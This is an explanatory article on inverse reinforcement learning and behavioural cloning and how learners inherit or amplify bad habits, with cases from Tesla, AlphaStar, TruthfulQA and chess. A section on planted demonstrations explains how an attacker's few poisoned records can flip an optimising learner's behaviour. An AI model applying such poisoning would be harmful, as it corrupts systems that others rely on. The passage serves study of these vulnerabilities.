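# Harmful traits acquired through inverse reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning

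## What are apprenticeship learning and inverse reinforcement learning?

Apprenticeship learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from examples of a demonstrator doing it. The demonstrator is usually a person, such as a driver, a worker guiding a robot arm or the writer of a model answer, but can be another machine. The learner may simply copy the demonstrator's actions, which is called behavioural cloning. Or it may infer what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, express that as a score, and plan its own actions to earn a high score. Inferring the score from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a score and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it.

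These methods are attractive because people can do many things they cannot specify. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as its example. A good driver keeps a safe distance, stays clear of the kerb and of pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed and doesn't change lanes too often. To program that as a score, someone has to say exactly how much each of these counts against the others. Abbeel and Ng considered themselves competent drivers but did not believe they could do this. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, makes the same point by asking what a person is optimising when riding a bicycle. He is less sure that the approach makes sense in finance, where money already provides the reward.

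### States, actions, rewards and demonstrations

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. At each step an agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. A reward function gives each state a number for how desirable it is. In some versions the number also depends on the action.

In symbols the process is a tuple $(S, A, P, \gamma, D, R)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, $D$ is the distribution of starting states, and $R(s)$ is the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the discounted reward that it collects on average:

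$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

An optimal policy is one with the highest value. A demonstration is a recorded run, or trajectory, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. It contains states and actions but no rewards, so the inverse problem is to infer the rewards.

A hypothetical driver comes to 100 stop signs, rolls through 90 and stops at 10. The state is "at a stop sign", the actions are "roll" and "stop", and each encounter is a one-step decision process. A learner cannot determine from this record whether the driver was impatient, was distracted, or believed that stopping is unnecessary at empty junctions.

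### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning treats the demonstrations as an ordinary prediction problem. The situations are the inputs, the demonstrator's actions are the correct answers, and training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a policy to make those answers as probable as possible. With $N$ recorded pairs of state and action, the usual training loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

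For the driver, if the policy rolls through a sign with probability $p$, the loss is $-0.9\log p - 0.1\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.9$. The clone therefore rolls through nine signs in ten. A policy that always rolled would have infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to the ten stops the driver made. The calculation doesn't involve a goal or any view of whether rolling is a good idea.

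### Ng and Russell: which rewards would make this behaviour optimal?

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented early IRL algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally and asked which reward functions would make the demonstrator's behavior optimal.

Suppose there are finitely many states, and label the actions so that the demonstrator's choice in every state is $a_1$. Write $R$ for the list of rewards, one per state, and $P_a$ for the table of transition probabilities under action $a$. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also lecture slides, derives the test from the definition of an optimal policy. The reward of the present state is the same whatever the agent does next, so it drops out of the comparison between actions. What remains is that $a_1$ must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that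 any other action leads to. The values of the states under the demonstrator's policy are $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Put together, the policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

where the sign means that every entry is at least zero. A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because then all behaviour is equally good. So do a great many others, and the data alone cannot choose among them. Ng and Russell added two preferences, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) sets out. The chosen reward should make the demonstrator's action beat the next best one by as much as possible, within a cap on the size of the rewards. It should also be small and simple, with a penalty that pushes most states' rewards to zero. Both preferences fit into a linear programme, a kind of optimisation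 problem that computers solve quickly. For the more realistic case, where the learner has a handful of recorded runs instead of the full policy, Ng and Russell gave a further algorithm that alternates between adjusting the reward and computing the policy that is best for it.

The assumption of optimality fits the stop-sign driver badly. A perfect optimiser mixes two actions only if they are worth the same, so 90 rolls and 10 stops would imply that the driver values rolling and stopping equally. That interpretation ignores how much more often the driver rolled.

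### Abbeel and Ng: matching features

Four years later Abbeel and Ng found a way to perform as well as the demonstrator without recovering the true reward. They described each state by $k$ features $\phi(s)$, each between 0 and 1: whether the car has just hit another, whether it is in the middle lane, and so on. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, $R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$, with the weights $w^*$ unknown. The value of a policy is then $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where

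$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

are its feature expectations: roughly, how much of each feature the policy runs into over time. If the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's, the two policies' values differ by at most $\varepsilon$, for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The learner can leave $w^*$ unknown and just match the features. The algorithm goes like this:

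1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations by averaging over the demonstrations. Pick any starting policy and compute its feature expectations too.
2. Find the weights $w$ under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. This is the IRL step, a guess at what the demonstrator is after.
3. If that margin is no more than $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward $w \cdot \phi$, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

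At the end, either a person picks a good policy from the collection, or the learner mixes several by choosing one at random at the start of each run, so that its average behavior matches the demonstrations. For the driver, a 90 to 10 mix of a policy that always rolls through stop signs and one that always stops matches the record perfectly. The result is odd, though, because the car stops at every sign on one drive in ten.

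Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They tested the algorithm in a driving simulator with five driving styles, some deliberately bad. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each style, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and they picked a policy by looking at the results. The table gives the collision feature, which is zero for a driver who never collides.

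| Style demonstrated | Collisions, demonstrator | Collisions, learned policy | Inferred weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions above all | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Off-road, returning to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

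The method reproduced the nasty driver as faithfully as the nice one, and the nasty policy collided slightly more than its teacher did. The driver in the last row was indifferent to other cars, yet the inferred reward for hitting them was slightly above zero, a small case of indifference turning into a preference. The number doesn't matter much, though, because Abbeel and Ng guarantee only performance, not the weights themselves.

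### Maximum entropy: a demonstrator who is only roughly rational

Many different mixtures of policies match the same features, and Abbeel and Ng had no principle for choosing between them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one. Among all the probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's average features, take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is most non-committal about everything else. That distribution turns out to have a simple form. A path $\zeta$ with total feature counts $f_\zeta$ has probability

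$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $\theta$ are the reward weights and $Z(\theta)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely than worse ones.

This amounts to a theory of how the demonstrator chooses, called Boltzmann rationality. In its general version, the probability of a choice is proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{value}}$, where $\beta$ is a rationality parameter. The demonstrator picks at random when $\beta = 0$ and almost always picks the best option when $\beta$ is large. The formula of Ziebart and colleagues has no explicit $\beta$, which is the same as setting it to 1.

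Now the driver's record has a definite meaning. With a single choice between two actions,

$$\frac{P(\text{roll})}{P(\text{stop})} = e^{\beta\,(R_{\text{roll}} - R_{\text{stop}})} = \frac{90}{10} = 9$$

so $R_{\text{roll}} - R_{\text{stop}} = \ln 9 / \beta$. With $\beta = 1$ the inferred reward of rolling exceeds that of stopping by $\ln 9$, about 2.20. Had the learner assumed $\beta = 2$, the gap would have been half that, about 1.10, because the record fixes only the product of beta and the gap.

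Longer tasks have no such shortcut, so the learner starts from a guess at $\theta$ and adjusts it step by step. It works backwards from the end of the task to compute how probable each action is under that guess, then forwards to compute how often each state should occur, which gives the predicted feature counts. The demonstrator's feature counts minus the predicted ones are the gradient of the likelihood, the direction in which to move the weights. On the stop-sign data, with one weight on rolling, a guess of 0 predicts 50 rolls in 100, but the data contain 90, so the weight must rise. A weight of 1 predicts about 73 rolls, and a weight of 2 about 88. At 2.20 the prediction is 90, and the adjustment stops. The feature counts now match, so the guarantee of Abbeel and Ng applies here too.

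Ziebart and colleagues tested this on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in and around Pittsburgh. The road network had over 300,000 segments, represented in the model by road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. On 7,403 trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for predicting the fastest route and 77.7% for the best rival IRL model. The lead over the rival model was small but statistically significant.

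The models differ partly because the rival model applied the exponential rule to each action instead of to whole routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first turning. The rival model splits the probability evenly between the two possible first turnings, so the route that shares no turning gets 50% and the other two get 25% each, even though it is no better than they are. The models can't differ in this way when the choice has only one step, like the driver's.

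When the outcomes of actions are uncertain, the original method biases the model towards actions with unpredictable and possibly risky results. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that this happens because entropy over whole paths counts the randomness of the world as well as that of the demonstrator. The later causal version counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices. Both versions treat any action that falls short of the best as a random mistake. This assumption is convenient because people often fall short and it gives any set of demonstrations some probability, but it may not fit a driver who rolls through 90 signs.

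### Why infer a reward at all?

Cloning is simpler than learning a reward, but one argument for learning a reward is that it can transfer to new settings. A clone of a Pittsburgh taxi driver that had memorised which way to turn at each junction would be useless in another city, whereas reward weights on turns, speeds and road types apply wherever roads have those features. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) makes this point about feature-based rewards in general.

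Abbeel and Ng found some evidence that inferring the reward first also reduces the number of demonstrations needed. On a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, their method came close to the demonstrator's performance after only a few example runs. A learner that copied the demonstrator's action in familiar cells and moved at random elsewhere needed far more. The test favored their method because the method's features exactly matched the regions where the true rewards lay.

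The other argument is that a learner that infers a reward can outperform its demonstrator. A perfect clone is only as good as the demonstrator. But if the demonstrator only partly achieved its aim, a planner that knows the aim may do better. This depends on inferring the right aim. A planner that simply maximised the driver's inferred reward would roll through all 100 signs.

### Where learning from demonstrations is used

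These methods have traditionally been used mainly in robotics. Abbeel, Ng and Adam Coates used apprenticeship learning to make a helicopter perform flips, rolls and other aerobatic manoeuvres. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) counts imitation learning among the field's core techniques and describes a shift towards single models that map sensor readings straight to actions, including vision-language-action models. Training such a model on recordings of people operating the robot is behavioural cloning with a very large network. Gleave and Toyer note that carmakers can cheaply gather driving demonstrations from their own customers.

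Developers often train a language model further on example responses. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, is a less obvious case of cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the demonstrator is whoever wrote the example. The loss is the one given above. Nobody infers a reward at this stage, and the model learns to write what its demonstrators would probably have written.

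A learner can acquire harmful traits from demonstrations in three ways. It can copy the demonstrator's bad behaviour, as the clone of the stop-sign driver does. It can infer the wrong reward from the behaviour, for example by mistaking haste or inattention for a preference. It can also form dispositions that no demonstrator showed, because the demonstrations don't determine how it will act in situations they didn't cover.

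## When does a learner copy its demonstrator's bad habits?

A clone copies a bad habit about as often as it appears in the demonstrations, but an agent that infers a reward and then maximises it either drops the habit completely or follows it every time. If the stop-sign driver had rolled 60 times in 100 instead of 90, the inferred advantage of rolling would have been ln 1.5, or about 0.41, instead of 2.20, and the maximiser would still have rolled through every sign.

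### Why optimisation can strengthen a habit

The strengthening happens after the learner has inferred the reward. Suppose the learner assumes a rationality of $\beta$ when it interprets the driver, and then picks its own actions by the same Boltzmann rule with a rationality of $\beta'$. If the driver rolled with frequency $p$, the agent's odds of rolling are

$$\frac{P(\text{roll})}{P(\text{stop})} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\beta'/\beta}$$

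The agent reproduces the driver's odds exactly when $\beta' = \beta$. A larger $\beta'$ pushes it towards whichever action was more common, and full optimisation is the limit as $\beta'$ goes to infinity. The table uses $\beta = 1$.

| Driver and clone roll | Inferred advantage of rolling | Agent with $\beta' = 2$ rolls | Full optimiser rolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | 1% | 0% |
| 40% | −0.41 | 31% | 0% |
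| 51% | 0.04 | 52% | 100% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 69% | 100% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 99% | 100% |

So optimisation removes a habit that the driver shows less than half the time and makes it universal if the driver shows it more than half the time. If the driver's rate rises from 40% to 60%, the clone's rate also rises by 20 percentage points, while the optimiser goes from never showing the habit to always showing it.

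The size of the advantage matters once the reward has other terms. A penalty of 0.5 for rolling would stop the optimiser trained on the 60% driver from rolling, but the one trained on the 90% driver needs a penalty above 2.20. It also matters what the state includes. The driver may have stopped at exactly the ten signs where another car was coming. If the learner's description of the state leaves out other cars, the clone stops at one sign in ten at random, and the optimiser never stops, even at the ten signs where stopping mattered most.

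On a longer drive, an optimiser can also create more opportunities for the habit. If the learner has recorded the preference as a bonus for each stop sign rolled through, a planner may choose a route with more stop signs, which no demonstrator did. Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" policy collided slightly more than its demonstrator, which may be a mild example of strengthening, but it was learned from so little driving that the difference could easily be noise.

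### Tesla and the rolling stop

Real cars have also rolled through stop signs. In the best-known case, Tesla designed the behavior as a feature, though it looks like imitation. In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars with its Full Self-Driving software, a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while a person supervises, because they could pass through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph without halting. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes the feature, introduced in October 2020. The owner had to switch it on, and it worked only if the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists, had a clear enough view, and was at a junction where every road had a limit of 30 mph or less. Otherwise the car stopped. A cloned habit has no such list of conditions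 and no switch. Tesla met the regulator twice that January and then decided to disable the feature, saying that it knew of no crashes.

A larger recall in February 2023 covered 362,758 cars. Fortune (2023) reported that the faults included failing to come to a complete stop and driving straight from turn-only lanes. This recall also came before Tesla moved to a system trained to imitate drivers in version 12 of its software.

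Elon Musk demonstrated version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in a live stream in August 2023. He said that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ code and that the new version had basically none of it, so it had no explicit rule for stopping at stop signs. Tesla had trained it on video from its customers' cars. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that at one junction the car slowed for a stop sign but drove over the painted marker without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that data Tesla had analysed showed that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

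This is the closest thing to a public example of the stop-sign clone, but it involves only one sign on one drive, and a car can also fail to stop because it misjudged the junction.

Tesla trained on its customers' driving only where the person "handled a situation well", according to Dhaval Shroff, a Tesla engineer. Greenspun, a blogger, quotes this from Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk. Human labellers graded the clips, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

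Grading of this kind should remove swerving, tailgating and other driving that passengers would complain about. It is less likely to remove rolling stops, because few passengers would take off a star for one. If Elluswamy's figure is right, 10,000 randomly chosen clips of stop signs would contain about 50 full stops, and a labeller who rejected every roll would discard almost every clip. That would explain why Tesla needed separate training for stop signs, although neither Musk nor Elluswamy gave this reason.

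Breaking a rule is sometimes the right thing to do. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from ‘rules-based’ approach* describes a demonstration in which Shroff showed the learned system driving around bins, debris and fallen traffic cones, breaking some rules where necessary. It adds that regulators were studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate people who creep at stop signs. In *Article 39*, a submission for European approval, Tesla describes a network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans" and asks for permission to exceed the detected speed limit when the surrounding traffic does. Tesla also reports 40–69% fewer major collisions than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The comparison doesn't control for weather, traffic density or time of day, but a system could well copy minor violations and still crash less often than people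 do.

NHTSA has since looked into more serious violations. Its inquiry *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), opened in October 2025, covered about 2.9 million cars and 58 reported incidents, with 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. Most reports concerned cars that drove through red lights or into opposing lanes. A year later, the regulator was evaluating a petition about driverless Teslas that allegedly speed near schools, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

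No public evidence ties these later violations to imitation. When the regulator opened its 2025 inquiry, it did not name training as a cause. It reported that several cars ran the red light at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and that at least some cars in the red-light crashes had first stopped completely. That looks more like a failure to read particular signals than a habit learned from millions of drivers.

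### Did AlphaStar inherit useless clicks?

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned by imitating recorded human games. Versions of the program then played one another and learned from the results through reinforcement learning. By December 2018, AlphaStar had beaten two professional players, TLO and MaNa, five games to nil each.

People who play StarCraft click far more than they need to, for example by repeating the same movement order. After AlphaStar's matches, Aleksi Pietikäinen argued in a blog post that the program had picked up this habit and couldn't unlearn it. He suspected that DeepMind had wanted to limit the program to a human click rate, but that useless clicks would have used up most of that limit. A looser limit then let it exceed 1,000 actions per minute in important fights, by his count, which is faster than any person can sustain.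 He presented this as the most likely explanation, but had no direct evidence of what DeepMind had tried.

DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) averaged 277 actions per minute, while the human players MaNa and TLO averaged 390 and 678. DeepMind attributed AlphaStar's low rate partly to learning from human replays. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's rapid-fire keys had inflated his figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

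Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders at DeepMind, confirmed the habit in a public question-and-answer session, saying that the agents were often "spammy" because they had learned by imitation. He also described the limits DeepMind had taken from human statistics, which were 600 actions per minute averaged over five seconds, falling to 300 over a full minute. The five-second limit allows 50 actions, and a program could use all 50 in the first second without breaking it. His colleague David Silver said that training included a term that kept the agents trying human-like behaviour with some probability throughout.

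The useless clicks were real, and Silver's term is a plausible reason why they lasted. Neither researcher said that the clicks had forced DeepMind to loosen the limit. In Pietikäinen's argument, the looser limit makes the habit harmful, because useless clicks don't win fights. Someone could test whether the clicks made a looser limit necessary by removing them from the replays, retraining the program under a tight limit and seeing how well it plays.

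The case also differs from the stop-sign optimiser because AlphaStar's reward was for winning and was not inferred from behaviour. Redundant clicks barely affect the chance of winning, so reinforcement learning created little pressure to remove or increase them.

### Planted demonstrations

Some bad demonstrations are deliberate. In a conference poster, *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities*, Alipanah and Pant (2025) tested how much a few of them could damage maximum-entropy IRL. The learner received 1,000 demonstrations in Cliff World, a small simulated environment, some from an expert and the rest from an adversary. The adversary chose the behaviour with the lowest true return that kept its feature counts within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, so that its runs would look roughly like expert runs.

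When 10% of the demonstrations were malicious, the resulting policy's average return fell by about 10 units. The losses grew almost in proportion to both $\delta$, the adversary's share of the demonstrations, and $\epsilon$, the limit on how far the adversary could depart from the expert's features. When $\epsilon$ was very small, the adversary did little damage even with a large share.

This is roughly what the mathematics of feature matching would predict. The learner tries to match the average feature counts of everything it receives:

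$$(1-\delta)\,f_{\text{expert}} + \delta\, f_{\text{adversary}} = f_{\text{expert}} + \delta\,(f_{\text{adversary}} - f_{\text{expert}})$$

The adversary can therefore move the target by at most $\delta\epsilon$. A learner that matches the shifted target loses at most an amount of value proportional to the shift, by Abbeel and Ng's guarantee.

An optimiser that acts on the inferred reward doesn't have that protection. Suppose 900 honest records show a driver rolling through 45% of stop signs, and an attacker adds 100 planted records that are all rolls. The total rises from 405 rolls in 900 to 505 in 1,000. The clone then rolls 50.5% of the time instead of 45%, but the optimiser switches from always stopping to always rolling. If the honest driver rolls only 30% of the time, the same attack raises the overall rate to 37%, and the optimiser still stops at every sign. A small number of planted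 demonstrations is most dangerous when the honest ones are almost evenly split.

Alipanah and Pant's experiment is small and uses one toy task, so the ten-unit loss doesn't carry over to other settings. But the experiment does show that an attacker doesn't need to supply most of the data.

### Falsehoods that people repeat

Training a language model to predict human text encourages it to repeat popular mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls these imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that are likely under the distribution of the model's training text. A model's answer that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck may be one, because the model may have accurately learned a pattern in that text. A wrong answer to a multiplication problem usually doesn't count, because the model has failed to learn how to multiply.

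Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model they tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged helpful answers, was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model, for example, was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

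Smaller models scored higher on truthfulness partly because they said very little, and the scoring counts even "no comment" as truthful. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model explained that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, which is true but uninformative. The largest repeated the superstition about bad luck. Larger models were less truthful but also more informative.

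Another possible explanation was that the wording of the questions confused GPT-3, which might have happened because Lin and colleagues had dropped questions it consistently answered correctly. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia with the same form, and the larger models did better on these. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference, and the GPT-Neo/J models showed the same trend although nobody had selected questions against them. These results make imitation the best explanation for much of the failure, though Lin and colleagues accepted that some questions may exploit other weaknesses.

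These results come from models from 2021 and earlier, most of which had been trained only to predict text. Models released soon afterwards, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, did better but remained well below the human score. The figures don't measure how often a 2026 assistant repeats a misconception. Lin and colleagues expected further training with other objectives to help more than increasing model size alone.

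This test relates to the stop-sign example through temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its likelier outputs. In the usual formula, halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling $\beta'$ in the table above. The models in the test answered at temperature zero, so they always chose the most probable next piece of text. If a superstition is more common than the correct answer in the relevant text, a model at temperature zero can give the superstition every time.

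### Can an imitator be better than its demonstrators?

Lowering the temperature can also remove mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models only to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess, leaving out players above a chosen rating. When the temperature was close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500, better than anyone they had learned from.

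This result requires low temperature. In the idealised version, several experts are equally likely to have supplied the answer in any situation, so a perfect imitator reproduces the average of their behaviour. Its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best expert's. At low temperature the imitator instead takes something like a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues proved that this beats the best expert when the demonstrations come from a single expert who makes random mistakes, or from a group whose members are each good in different situations and act at random elsewhere.

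Most of the gain in chess came from a few positions. For the model with the 1000 cap, lowering the temperature from ordinary to near zero raised the average estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 39.95%, but in some positions it rose by more than five percentage points. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and that different players make different blunders.

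The vote works only if the mistakes differ. Suppose players find the best move in some position 40% of the time. If the other 60% is spread evenly over six bad moves, each gets 10%, and a model at temperature zero always plays the best move. If everyone who goes wrong makes the same mistake, that mistake gets 60% and the model always plays it, even though the players find the best move just as often. Zhang and colleagues studied the first kind of error. The second follows from the same arithmetic and is what happens with the driver who rolls through 60 stop signs in 100.

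A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, failed to beat its demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues suggested this was because these players' games were less varied, and found that the range of moves in common positions narrowed as the rating cap rose. That supports their explanation, but with only three datasets it doesn't rule out others.

Averaging can therefore let an imitator outperform its teachers when their mistakes are scattered, but it does little to remove a habit that most of them share. There may be other ways to improve on a teacher. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this averaging, which it calls skill denoising, from skill selection and skill generalisation, and studies all three using simulated experts with different areas of knowledge. A learner that could select the right expert might follow a competent minority instead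 of copying a common mistake. At a stop sign, that minority is one driver in 200 by Elluswamy's figure, and training a learner only to predict drivers' behaviour does not teach it to favour that driver over the other 199.

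## What happens when the demonstrator's mistakes are read as wishes?

If a learner assumes that its demonstrator is roughly rational, it interprets any repeated mistake as part of the reward. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, as they did in the chess games, but a systematic mistake shifts the inferred reward in the same direction every time.

Suppose the stop-sign driver wants to stop at every sign but fails to notice nine in ten of them. The record looks the same as before, so the learner again infers an advantage of 2.20 for rolling. More data makes the learner more confident in a preference the driver doesn't have, because the standard error of the estimate falls from about 0.33 after 100 signs to 0.03 after 10,000.

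Suppose a bias adds $b(a)$ to how attractive action $a$ seems, so that the demonstrator chooses $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta(R(a)+b(a))}$. A learner that doesn't model the bias recovers $R + b$ and treats all of it as reward. This is an example of misspecification, a mismatch between how the learner assumes the demonstrator chooses and how the demonstrator actually chooses.

### Temptation on the way to lunch

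*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) built two human failings, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, into the learner's model. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$, where $k$ sets how strong the discounting is. Rewards gain value steeply as they get close, so people can abandon their own plans.

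Their example is a person walking to lunch in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. Suppose, for illustration, that $k = 1$, a donut is worth 10 and a café meal is worth 24. The nearer donut shop is three steps away. The café is six steps away by a direct route that passes the other donut shop after four. At the start, the café's discounted value is 24/7, or about 3.4, and the nearer donut's is 10/4, or 2.5, so the walker heads for the café. Four steps later, at the door of the second donut shop, a donut is worth the full 10 and the café, still two steps away, is worth only 24/3, or 8, so the walker goes in for a donut. An ordinary exponential discounter would never switch, because both values would grow by the same factor at each step.

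Evans and colleagues call this walker naive. A sophisticated walker foresees the temptation and takes a detour. If the detour puts the café seven steps away, the café is worth 24/8, or 3.0, at the start, which is still more than the nearer donut is worth.

Both walkers choose actions with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha\,\mathrm{EU}}$, where $\alpha$ plays the part of $\beta$ and the expected utility is

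$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\right]$$

The naive and sophisticated walkers differ only in how they predict their own next action $a'$. The naive walker uses delay $d+1$, as if its future self will weigh things as it does now, while the sophisticated walker uses delay 0, which is how it will actually choose.

The learner then considers many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount strength, noise and type of walker, and uses Bayes' rule to weight each by how well it predicts the observed path. Someone who preferred donuts would have gone to the nearer shop, and someone who valued the café enough would have walked past the second shop. With the numbers above, and ignoring noise, only a café value between 17.5 and 30 produces the naive path.

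In the most informative test, the person ate at the donut shop twice and at the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the café visit as noise. The model of Evans and colleagues gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. Of 50 human judges who saw the same three lunches, 54% (±7 points) agreed. An even split falls within that margin, so this is weak evidence that people attribute the donut visits to temptation. The judges' disagreement does suggest that the behaviour is ambiguous, which a learner that mostly counts visits would miss.

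False beliefs add to the ambiguity. If the detour also passes a noodle shop that has closed, the person may have been heading there without knowing it was closed. The same path would then be evidence of a strong preference for noodles.

### Actions, information and plans

Steinhardt and Evans pointed out in their 2017 essay *Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner can also be wrong about which actions were available to a person, what the person knew and what they were planning.

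If the learner wrongly assumes that someone could have done something, it may infer that they strongly dislike doing it. It also has to decide what counts as an action, since a pilot who hits back at an attacker by reflex may not be expressing a value. The learner can just as easily misjudge what a person knows or remembers. Someone who walks to a café without knowing it has closed may seem to enjoy walking, and someone who keeps forgetting passwords may seem to like resetting them.

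Procrastination can lead a model to assign a high probability to the wrong preferences. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person who had nine days to finish a tedious task and left it until the last day. After six days of waiting, a model that allowed only for random noise assigned a very high probability to finishing the task mattering less to the person than avoiding the work. A model that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned this a high probability. When the person finally did the work, the noise-only model returned roughly to its starting estimate, because only a lot of noise could explain the whole sequence. By then, an assistant acting on the day-six estimate might have cancelled the task.

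Long-term plans create a subtler problem. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model on which the person simply enjoys boring work predicts 99 days out of 100 correctly. If it gives the boring work a probability of 0.99 every day, the log probability of the full record is

$$99\ln 0.99 + \ln 0.01 \approx -5.6$$

A model that includes the goal, but with slight uncertainty about how the person will pursue it, gives each day's action a probability of 0.94 and scores $100 \ln 0.94$, or about $-6.2$. The wrong explanation scores better, but it would predict that the person will carry on with the boring work even after a shortcut to the goal appears.

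Testing predictions in new situations would catch that error, but not all others. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well across many circumstances but may still be false.

### Which errors leave the inferred reward usable?

Some misspecification is harmless, and Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out mathematically which kinds are. Suppose the learner assumes that people turn rewards into behaviour by a rule $f$, while the demonstrator really uses a rule $g$. With unlimited data, the learner infers a reward $R_h$ that explains the behaviour, so that $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward. Skalse and Abate asked when $R_h$ and $R^*$ have the same best policies, and when the two rewards rank all policies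 in the same order. The second question matters if the learner can't reach the best policy and has to choose among worse ones.

| Learner assumes the demonstrator is | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any error, if the demonstrator takes the best action most often in every state and sometimes takes each of the others | A wrong $\beta$ only |
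| Maximising causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on entropy only |

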